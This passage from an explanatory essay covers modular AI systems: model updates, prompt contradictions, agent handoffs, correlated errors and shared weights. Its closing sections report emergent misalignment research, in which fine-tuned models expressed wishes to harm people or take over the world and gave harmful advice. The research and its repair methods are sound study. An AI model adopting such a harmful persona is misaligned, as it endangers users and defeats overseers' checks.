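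Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the instruction-following test when the scoring software required exact compliance, but only 0.04 points lower when it ignored small formatting differences. The loss was almost entirely in form. Such errors might still cause a program that has to read the output to fail, but automatic checks and corrections can help. In mathematics, where the score dropped four points, the scoring software could nearly always find the model's answer, but more of the answers were wrong.

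Developers usually describe the behaviour they want in a *prompt*, the written instructions in the model's context. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a prompt a behavioural specification and warns that a new model may interpret the same words differently, for example by applying a safety rule more strictly. Engineers judge a software component's output against a specification that is separate from the component. A prompt is one of the component's inputs, so it can serve as an independent standard only if a person or another program compares the output with it.

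Prompts can also contradict themselves. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) analyses the prompts of three programming agents. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude Code contained an instruction to always use a to-do list tool and, in the parts about saving and submitting code, an instruction never to use it. A conventional program might stop with an error if its rules conflicted, but a language model produces output that follows one rule or the other. In Google's Gemini CLI, Mason found problems mainly where separately written parts of the prompt met. He traced a loss of stored information to the rigid format that one part prescribed for conversation summaries. Google independently reported and patched the symptom.

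Mason mostly studied the wording of the prompts, so his work doesn't show how often the contradictions cause mistakes. It does suggest that better checks on prompts are possible. He judged that software without a language model could have detected 20 of the 21 conflicts he labelled by hand in Claude Code's prompt. Such checks would make the instructions consistent, but they wouldn't show whether a model follows them.

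### Software specifications are weak too

Kästner and colleagues point out that the complete, formal specifications in computer science textbooks hardly ever appear in practice. Most specifications are informal and cover only part of a program's behaviour, leave out side effects, or are not written down at all. Engineers still build large systems from programs specified this way, so Kästner and colleagues do not conclude that learned components have broken software engineering.

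Even careful specifications can fail when parts are put together. In the early 1990s, telephone companies offered *call waiting*, which alerts a customer who is already on the phone to a second call, and *call forwarding*, which can divert a call to another number. Each feature made sense alone, but they conflicted when a customer had both and a second call arrived, because one would alert the customer and the other would divert the call. Engineers call this a *feature interaction*, unexpected behaviour that appears only when parts are combined.

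Similarly, one add-on for blogging software replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and the forecast never appears. The developers of each add-on could have anticipated the other, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of add-ons. Components can also interact through their physical surroundings. A heater, a fan and an automatic window can each work as intended while warm air from the heater passes the fan and leaves through the window. Kästner and colleagues quote the software researcher Michael Jackson as saying that "the physical world has no compositionality".

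Engineers use several methods that don't require perfect specifications. They run *integration tests*, which check parts together. Some of these tests check properties that should hold whatever the other parts do. For example, a captioner should always produce a short description, and a self-driving car should always recognise an obvious traffic light. Engineers also isolate parts from one another, as Android does when it stops one app from reading another's files. They also set default rules for unforeseen conflicts. A self-driving car can take the lowest speed if its components output different ones, and a phone's owner can choose which app opens a video when several Android apps could.

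The coat shop could use all these methods. It could test the whole help desk on old refund cases, and its payment service could reject any refund larger than the original charge. If the refund agent and the fraud agent disagree, the shop could pass the case to an employee. Lyu and colleagues recommend similar isolation for high-risk actions, with limits enforced in the software around a model because instructions in a prompt are unreliable protection. In their survey, 80.8% of respondents rated this practice effective.

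This reply weakens the case against modular AI considerably, because the methods already work in software whose specifications are incomplete, but the two situations still differ. Once telephone engineers had found the conflict between call waiting and call forwarding, they could write a rule to resolve it and check that the system followed it. Kästner and colleagues accept that software engineers can usually supply a missing specification in principle, and that nobody can specify a good caption. Default rules also have limits. The lowest speed is normally the safest, but there is no equally simple way to choose between two captions.

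A learned default rule can also bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the captioner's reranker may already work as such a rule. If the earlier models often mentioned people by mistake, the reranker could learn in training to rank captions that mention people lower. This would make the present system more reliable, but it would also fit the reranker to the earlier models' current mistakes, so improving the language model might require retraining the reranker.

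### Replacing parts that developers can only sample

If no specification determines whether a replacement is correct, developers have to judge it from samples of its behaviour. One answer per test item is not enough, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which comparing single answers missed 42% of the items on which behaviour had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. Xu and Wu's own comparison needed 135,000 answers. One person whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that running such tests after every code change would cost too much.

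Developers also have to test the parts together. If the coat shop had five AI components and each could run on an old or a new model, there would be 32 combinations. The shop doesn't have to try them all, because it can replace one component at a time and test the whole help desk after each step. But a good result shows only that the new component works with the current versions of the other four. If one of those changes, the shop may have to test again.

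Freezing the other components would keep old results valid for longer, which a team can do if it runs the models on its own machines. Customers of a hosted model have less control. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider may alter a model without changing the address customers send requests to, and recommends automatic tests that block an update until it meets the application's own requirements. If the provider offers fixed versions, customers can avoid silent changes until it withdraws the one they use. Kim found official notice periods ranging from two weeks to a year.

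The replacement inference therefore holds best for the ordinary services around a model, such as the shop's payment service. It also holds fairly well for AI components whose output developers can check against a known answer, such as a model that reads order numbers from photographs, since the shop can compare each number with its records. The inference is much weaker for a model that writes letters or weighs excuses, and weaker still if developers have tuned other components to its faults.

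Splitting a system still lets developers choose a model version for each component. If the shop runs its whole help desk on one model, it has to accept an update's losses along with its gains, and Xu and Wu found both in every update they tested. With separate components, the shop could use the new model for fraud checks, keep the old one for letters while it remains available, and reverse either decision if complaints rise.

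## What is lost and gained when AI components pass work in natural language?

A coat shop that chooses a separate model for each part of its help desk still has to pass work between the parts. Handoffs in natural language make the parts easier to connect than fixed fields would, but facts can get lost.

### An exact call and a written note

When a checkout service sends a request to charge £80, the request may arrive late or not at all, but the amount never turns into a vague phrase such as "a moderate sum". If the request is lost, the missing reply is a sign that something went wrong.

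Suppose the claims agent has inspected the photograph of the torn sleeve and read a dozen messages from the customer. It hands the case to the letter-writing agent with a short note: "Sleeve tore after a month. Claim valid, refund approved." The customer wanted a repair because the shop no longer sells that coat, but the note leaves this out, so the letter-writing agent writes a polite letter offering the wrong remedy. No part of the system has crashed, and nothing in the note shows that a fact is missing. A summary can also make a fact less precise. "Bought recently" is a fair description of a coat bought 29 days ago, but if the shop's policy changes after 28 days, the next agent needs the exact number.

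If the claims agent passed on everything it had read, the letter-writing agent would have to work with the same long context that the shop wanted to divide, so the split would achieve little.

A strict message format doesn't stop AI components from passing on false information. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) describes a pilot in which agents worked out the value-added tax on 40 invented cross-border sales. Each sale needed five linked decisions, such as which country's rules applied. Santos kept the tools, model and record format the same and varied only how many agents shared the decisions. Every arrangement kept working when an agent timed out, a kind of fault software engineers have long designed for, or when a shared tool went offline. But when Santos inserted one false record in the correct format, it passed every format check, and accuracy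 fell in every arrangement. It fell most where the decisions were split among the most agents.

### Connecting parts that share no format

Free text also lets components pass on information that nobody planned for. If the shop's fraud team wants its conventional service to report a new warning sign, someone has to add a field and the receiving team has to write code that uses it. A fraud agent can write that the customer's delivery address changed twice this week, and the letter-writing agent can take this into account. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that older methods of coordinating programs assume structured messages, which limits their use with language-model agents.

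Requiring a model to write in a strict format can itself cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), a shared code base for comparing multi-agent methods, examines a system that requires a model to list a set number of helpers in a prescribed form. With a model of 14 billion weights, format errors accounted for 53% of the failures on one general-knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. This was an unusually bad case with a small model, so the figures show how serious the problem can get but are weak evidence of how common it is.

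Agents can also ask each other questions. A conventional payment service that receives a request without a currency can only return an error, but the letter-writing agent could ask whether the customer wanted a refund or a repair, and the claims agent could answer from the messages in its context. This can recover details that a one-way summary left out, but only if the letter-writing agent asks. In the coat example it probably wouldn't, because the note looked complete.

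### How often are messages to blame?

In the best-known attempt to count such failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted the errors in recorded runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 200 runs attributed 41.8% of failures to how people had specified the task and the roles, 36.9% to misalignment between agents and 21.3% to poor checking of the results. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger collection of more than 1,600 runs that uses the same 14 types.

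The middle group makes up more than a third of the failures, but it covers much more than handoffs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, gives a rate for each type. The largest in the middle group is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, at 13.2% of failures, and drifting away from the task accounts for another 7.4%. Both can happen to an agent working alone. The types that clearly involve messages add up to less than a tenth of the failures: failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.8%).

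That is probably an underestimate, because a reader of a run's record can more easily notice a question that an agent should have asked than a fact that never appeared. The percentages also describe the mix of failures, so they don't show how often a handoff goes wrong or whether a single agent would have done better. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures, but it too draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often agents succeed despite poor messages.

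*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how an error can gain credibility as agents pass it on. In one example, several agents estimated a probability in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident figure without checking whether the evidence they had received had any substance. A guess may read like an established finding after two agents have restated it, whereas programs can relay a charge of £80 any number of times without changing it.

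### Why a summary can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect handoffs to do harm. Let C be everything in a single agent's context, let M be a message that another agent writes from C, and let Y be the correct answer. The *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, states that

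I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I(Y; C) is the *mutual information* between the answer and the context, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The customer's dozen messages contain a good deal of information about which remedy she wants. A note written from those messages can preserve all or part of that information, but can't add to it.

The same holds for the best achievable error rate. Anyone who has C could write the message M from it and then apply the second agent's method to M alone. So the best method that starts from C must do at least as well as the best method that starts from M.

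The proof is sound, but it compares the best possible uses of C and M, so it in effect assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. A real model may overlook a sentence in a long record that it would have used in a short note. The proof also assumes that M is the second agent's only source. The letter-writing agent may recover what the note left out if it can look up the customer's original messages, and it may find information the first agent never had if it can check the stock records.

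### What happens with equal budgets

Multi-agent systems often generate more text than single agents, which can make dividing the work look more useful than it is. Tran and Kiela therefore gave both kinds of system the same maximum number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model generates as intermediate reasoning before it answers. They used two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require several linked facts. A question of this kind would be "In which country was the founder of the company that made this car born?"

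They tested four models and several ways of arranging the agents. In the sequential arrangement, one agent plans the steps, others carry them out in order and pass text forward, and a final agent writes the answer. In the parallel arrangement, the workers handle separate parts of the question at the same time. In the other arrangements, several agents get the whole question and take different roles, debate their answers, or answer independently and leave a judge to choose. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the models and both sets of questions.

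| Arrangement | Up to 100 tokens | Up to 1,000 tokens | Up to 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential steps | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel parts | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget except the smallest, where the models barely reasoned. With 10,000 tokens, the three arrangements that gave agents the whole question came within a point of the single agent, while the two that divided the question stayed about three or four points behind. Information lost in passing on partial results could explain this pattern, but so could a bad division of the question.

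Tran and Kiela also compared individual answers from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the single agent was right on 124 MuSiQue questions, and only the sequential agents were right on 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the sequential agents' reasoning but not in their final answer. The single agent lost the correct answer in the same way in nine of the 72 cases.

The contexts in these tests were fairly undemanding, and the agents had no tools. Tran and Kiela also damaged the text to test what happens when a single agent can make less use of its context. The single agent still did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the sequential agents were clearly ahead at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences never put the sequential agents ahead. They conclude that splitting helps most when one line of reasoning can't separate relevant from misleading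 information, and that length alone doesn't have this effect.

### Comparing a long context with a handoff

Love described a loss of accuracy as an agent's context grows, which is a more common problem than random damage to the context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) expresses this problem as a formula that compares the harm done by a long context with the harm done by a handoff.

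They consider a task that succeeds only if all L of its steps succeed. They measure each step by its *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of its chance of success. A step that works 99% of the time has a log-loss of about 0.01. The steps' chances of success multiply, so their log-losses add. Ten such steps have a total log-loss of about 0.1, which corresponds to a 90% chance of success.

In the simplest version of the model, a step's log-loss is g0 + λc, where c is the number of tokens in the context, λ is the extra loss from each token, and g0 is the loss with no context. The task description takes c0 tokens and each step adds k more, so a single agent has c0 + kt tokens in its context at step t.

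The alternative is to start a fresh agent after every step. Each new agent receives the task description and a summary of s tokens, so it always works with c0 + s + k tokens. Each handoff also adds a loss of h for whatever the summary failed to carry over. At step t, the single agent's longer context adds an extra loss of λ[k(t − 1) − s], and the handoff is worthwhile if this is greater than h. Adding up every step from the second to the last gives the total advantage of splitting:

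(L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h).

This is positive when L is greater than 2(h + λs)/(λk).

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose plausible values for the example, with 400 tokens added per transaction, 300 tokens per summary, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The formula gives 21.5, so splitting after every transaction is better once the ledger has at least 22 transactions. From the twelfth transaction on, each handoff does less harm than the longer context it replaces, but the system needs another ten transactions to make up for the earlier handoffs.

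A model that handles long contexts better has a smaller λ. If λ halves and nothing else changes, the formula gives 41.5, so the crossover moves from 22 transactions to 42. On a ledger of 22 transactions, the single agent's chance of success rises from about 52% to 70%, while the split system's rises from 52% to only 57%. A developer who had split the work at that length would now do better to merge it. If a model's accuracy didn't depend on context length, λ would be zero and splitting would never help, which matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion for perfect use of context.

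The crossover at 22 applies only to splitting after every transaction, which is rarely the best way to divide the work. For long tasks, Anchan and Sen put the best number of steps per agent at about √(2h/λk), which is between four and five in this example. With the same numbers, agents that handle five transactions each overtake the single agent when the ledger reaches eight transactions. Halving λ raises the best number of steps per agent to about six.

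The formula doesn't strictly require a second agent. A single agent that clears its context and continues from its own notes avoids the same build-up but risks the same omissions. Many arguments about the number of agents are therefore really about when to start a fresh context.

### A test on ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The agent had to keep an exact balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees and temporary holds. Some entries reversed an earlier transaction or released a hold but identified it only by reference number, so the agent had to find the amount earlier in its context or in a handoff note. One system used a single agent throughout, while the other started a new agent every five transactions and gave it a note from the previous agent.

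The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it held more than 36,000. To measure the effect of a handoff, Anchan and Sen ran the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once with a note. The agents with notes made fewer errors because their contexts were shorter. After adjusting for context length, Anchan and Sen estimated that the loss from a handoff was equivalent to about a 3.5% chance of failure. The estimate was very uncertain, and the data were compatible with no loss.

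They used only these measurements to predict how often each system would complete a ledger. The table compares the predictions with the results for 100 ledgers at each length. The scoring left out fees because each fee depends on the current balance, so one mistake makes every later fee wrong.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split system, predicted | Split system, observed |
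|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The split system did better at every length, and the predictions were within nine percentage points of the results. This is good evidence that a long context can do more harm than a handoff, but weaker evidence about the length at which splitting starts to help. The model's estimate for this length was ten transactions, with a plausible range from six to 27, but the shortest ledger tested had 20. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis only after finishing all the runs. The budgets weren't quite equal either, since the split system generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent at 20 transactions, although the totals were the same at 100.

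The task also suited written handoffs unusually well. The prompt told each outgoing agent to record the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, and no later entry referred to anything else. The note therefore worked much like a well-designed software interface. Nobody could write an equally complete list of what a letter-writing agent might need to know about a customer.

How much a long context hurts also depends on what counts as a failure. In a separate pilot, Anchan and Sen placed irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. Between 3.5% and 6% of the numbers were wrong, even with about 63,000 tokens of context. But the share of replies missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%, and 47 of those 51 replies still had the right number. A program that expected the answer line would have missed these correct answers, though a person could have read them.

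### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

In 2025 two AI companies gave developers conflicting advice about multi-agent systems. Anthropic reported the internal research test that Love cites, in which a team of agents did much better than a single agent but used several times as many tokens. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, considered such designs fragile. According to Santos's summary, Cognition argued that dividing the work spreads the context and the unstated decisions across the agents. For example, the coat shop's claims agent might treat a month as 30 days, while the letter-writing agent promises the customer a calendar month.

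Both companies may have been right about the tasks they had in mind. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. On a financial analysis task, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher on average than a single agent (0.631 versus 0.349). One agent could study company filings while another read regulatory news, and neither needed the other's results until the end.

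On a Minecraft planning task, every team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the item. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the first two jobs hardly needed doing. The 70% drop came from agents that worked separately and had their outputs joined only at the end, so information lost in messages between them can't explain it. The team with a coordinator scored about 50% lower than the single agent. Across all six tasks, the average effect of using several agents was close to zero.

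Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task. Their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in results, so the threshold is at most a rough guide. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), which examines six frameworks that design teams of agents automatically, includes an exception. According to Anchan and Sen, one of its tasks requires calculating several investors' transactions from long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when the researchers took the most common of several answers. When experts gave each investor a separate pair of agents, one to extract the figures and one to calculate, the score rose to 96.5, while total costs rose by only about 16%.

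The automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at roughly two to five times the cost. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* attributes the limited gains to designs that often amounted to asking the same question repeatedly. The experts had divided the task at a natural boundary, since one investor's calculation didn't depend on another's, and used ordinary code to pass the results along.

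*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes the most extreme split, which gives each move in the puzzle Towers of Hanoi to a fresh agent. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require just over a million moves. Leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more. The split system succeeded with twenty, using votes among several answers to catch mistakes. Voting works less well when copies of a model make the same error.

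Each agent received the exact position of every disk rather than a summary. Anchan and Sen show why that was essential. If each handoff had even a one-in-a-million chance of losing something important, a million handoffs would all succeed only about 37% of the time. With the loss of 0.02 from the ledger example, success would be practically impossible. The result shows that AI components can exchange work almost without loss when a few exact values describe the whole situation. But a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, and people often wouldn't need a language model for tasks that can be described so compactly.

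Exact messages don't guarantee that a split will help. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs and proofs that the programs were correct. In the split version, software divided each proof into precisely stated smaller goals and checked every result. On one benchmark, splitting raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 55.6% to 57.7%, but GPT-5's fell from 64.6% to 57.7% and Claude 4.5 Opus's from 74.1% to 66.7%, even though the split version had a larger nominal budget. Because the goals were exact, imprecise wording can't fully explain the declines. Agents that work on separate goals may also miss a better approach to the whole problem.

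Some of the gains from using several agents don't depend on giving them separate contexts. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, used one agent to generate formal engineering models and others to check and repair them. The generating and checking agents shared one conversation history. Across three language models, this arrangement reliably produced more syntactically valid outputs than a single agent did, but whether the content was more accurate depended on the language model. When a checker can recognise a fault from the output alone, a developer may be able to get the benefit of a second agent without the risk of losing information in a summary.

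Santos's tax pilot suggests that an intermediate number of workers may be best. Two such arrangements reached 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for one worker and 77% for five. But their lead over five workers was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance. A single agent with a matching token budget scored 6.5 points below the better of the two arrangements, a gap that chance could explain.

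### Which parts will developers rejoin?

When agents hand off work in writing, developers have a stronger reason to avoid unnecessary boundaries between them than between services. Faster hardware can shorten the delay of a call between services, but it can't restore a fact that a summary left out. Such losses also multiply over a long task and may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

The prediction that parts that interact heavily will end up together is less secure. Merging two agents also merges their contexts, and in the ledger experiment a long context did more harm than the handoffs. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to where the boundary should go. The Towers of Hanoi system made over a million handoffs without an error because each one carried everything the next agent needed, while the coat shop's claims agent might send one note and still leave out the fact that mattered.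 Boundaries between agents are most likely to disappear where later steps depend on details of earlier work that nobody can list in advance. Agents trained together might also learn to exchange internal codes that preserve more than a written summary.

The best place to split will probably move as models improve, but not always towards fewer parts. In Anchan and Sen's formula, a smaller λ favours the single agent, but better models may also write better summaries, which would lower h. Halving h alone moves the crossover from 22 transactions to 12, while halving both λ and h leaves it at 22, because it depends on their ratio. None of these studies measured how λ and h change from one generation of models to the next.

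The available comparisons give mixed evidence on whether stronger models benefit more from dividing the work. When Tran and Kiela tried successive versions of Gemini without a limit on thinking tokens, the single agent and the sequential agents both improved, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. On the investors' task, however, the expert design raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.5 points, gpt-oss-120b's by 10 and GPT-5's by 39.5. Dividing the work can't help much if a model makes too many mistakes even on a short piece of it. A stronger model may therefore make some splits unnecessary and others worthwhile for the first time.

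## Are components that share a model really separate?

The coat shop's claims agent and letter-writing agent have separate contexts and instructions, but the shop may run both on the same weights. More than four years after Drexler's 2019 report, Matthew Barnett objected that Drexler had neglected this arrangement. The report had given Barnett the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as they could, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. That approach made sense when training took little computation, but it became wasteful once a good model took something like 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers now train one *foundation model* on a broad range of data and adapt it to each job with a little extra computation.

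Barnett illustrated the saving with invented figures. If training a model from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion. The first task costs the same either way, but each later one is a thousand times cheaper. In Hanson's terms, this is a very large lump. Barnett still expected developers to specialise their models, because a small specialised model is cheaper to run than a general one. But most of these models would be built from a few base models, and he warned that faults in a base model might carry over to the models built from it.

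Drexler reassessed his report after OpenAI released GPT-4. He acknowledged having imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex to build, though he didn't think this objection was decisive. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He still thought the services framework fit well. Developers use fine-tuning and prompts to give a general model narrow roles, and he expected the leading applications to combine several models.

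Barnett and Drexler don't disagree much about the facts, since Drexler's definition of a service never required separate models. But services that run on one model are not necessarily independent. Components that share weights tend to make the same mistakes, and training that improves one component can change how another behaves.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose the shop has three instances of one model judge each refund claim and follows the majority. Each instance is wrong 5.5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

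3 × 0.055² × 0.945 + 0.055³ ≈ 0.9%.

Anchan and Sen, whose formula for handoffs appeared in the previous section, also model votes among copies whose errors are related. In their *common-shock* example, all the copies share a single outcome, right or wrong, with probability ρ. Otherwise each copy succeeds or fails on its own. The majority is then wrong with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ)V,

where ε is the error rate of one copy and V is the error rate of a vote among independent copies. In this example, ρ is also the correlation between any two copies' errors. The table applies the formula with ρ set to 0.12.

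| Voters | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, correlation 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 1.43% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.79% |
| 9 | 0.005% | 0.66% |

Adding voters moves V towards zero, but ρε stays at 0.12 × 5.5%, or about 0.7%. Compared with independent errors, correlated errors make a wrong decision about 1.6 times as likely with three voters and more than 100 times as likely with nine.

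Anchan and Sen offer these values only as an illustration, though they are of the same order as the results of a small pilot. They also show that the correlation alone doesn't determine the limit. Some photographs may be so misleading that each copy usually misreads them, and extra votes then make a wrong majority more likely. With each copy's error rate and the correlation unchanged, such photographs could keep the majority's error rate as high as 3.1%. If no photograph misleads a copy more than half the time, enough votes would remove nearly all the errors. Knowing which claims its model repeatedly gets wrong would therefore help the shop more than knowing the correlation.

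Shared errors also make it harder for one component to check another. In Anchan and Sen's model, a checker misses any error whose cause it shares. Suppose a fraud agent would catch 90% of the claims agent's errors if the two shared no causes of error. If they share the cause of half of those errors, the fraud agent catches only 45%. If the claims agent is wrong 5.5% of the time and gets one retry when an error is caught, as reliable as its first attempt, the final error rate is 3.2% instead of 0.8%.

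Engineers know that running several copies of a conventional program doesn't protect against a bug in its code, because every copy has the same bug. AI components that share a model are easier to misjudge because names like "investigator" and "reviewer" can make them sound like people with separate judgement.

### Do different makers' models make different mistakes?

The shop might expect more independent errors if it bought its fraud model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

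| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed modestly more often, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace after adjusting for other factors. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

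These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't replace the correlation of 0.12 in the voting formula. Models are also more likely to choose some wrong answers than others, and if a leaderboard's official answer is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these data can't show whether the link with accuracy has held since then. If it has, today's stronger models share even more of their errors.

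The study also gives two examples of how shared errors matter in practice. When one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may simply have been unsuitable, so shared error may not account for the whole difference.

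### A change for one task can alter others

Shared weights cause a different problem when a developer trains them further. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw but didn't mention it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

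The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards because the results were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect also depends on the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the rate on the selected questions was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for a 32-billion-weight programming model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

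The shared representation helps explain why the damage spreads. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice in a single field could also cause it. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature was associated with toxic characters in the text the model had learned from. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features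 with similar effects in four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that suggests why training would act on such a feature. A model can fit the flawed code by learning either a narrow rule about code or a general tendency to do harm, and training reaches the general solution more easily. If the coat shop trained its shared model to write letters that discourage valid claims, the fraud agent might also become harsher on customers. These experiments tested one model on unrelated questions, not a system like the shop's, but they are the closest available evidence.

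### How robust is the effect?

Emergent misalignment occurs in some models but far from all. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models, training each one twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect both times. Three others showed it once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since it found worse behaviour after insecure-code training in all four of the large models it examined. The many failures to reproduce the effect in small models are therefore weak evidence that a large model would not show it.

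Developers can often avoid the damage by stopping training early. In five of the seven affected training runs in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task without measurable misalignment. When the training data was reckless medical advice, all 12 models got worse on questions about safety and harm, and no early version had both learned 90% of the task and avoided the damage. Those questions are closer in subject to medical advice than to code, so some of this result may be ordinary learning rather than a surprising side effect.

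The training method also matters. In *full fine-tuning*, developers adjust all of a model's weights. In *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, whose *rank* limits how complex a change it can make. Drake and Eberstadt used both methods to train a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on the same insecure code. After LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a small add-on has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately, so it uses the general harmful tendency as a shortcut. After full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice, however, more than a fifth of answers were misaligned.

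Another objection is that nobody would train a useful model only on flawed code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that such narrow training is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in ordinary data. But ordinary data can have side effects too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. A well-intentioned team should expect smaller side effects than these experiments found, but there may still be some.

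Repairing a model is easier than showing that the repair worked. Wang and colleagues removed the measured misalignment with about 200 harmless training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a harder test, which trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of the standard questions, but some misalignment remained when prompts resembled the original coding data. A shop that retested only its letter-writing agent could miss a change in how the model responds to its fraud agent's prompts.

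### Can a trait pass through plain numbers?

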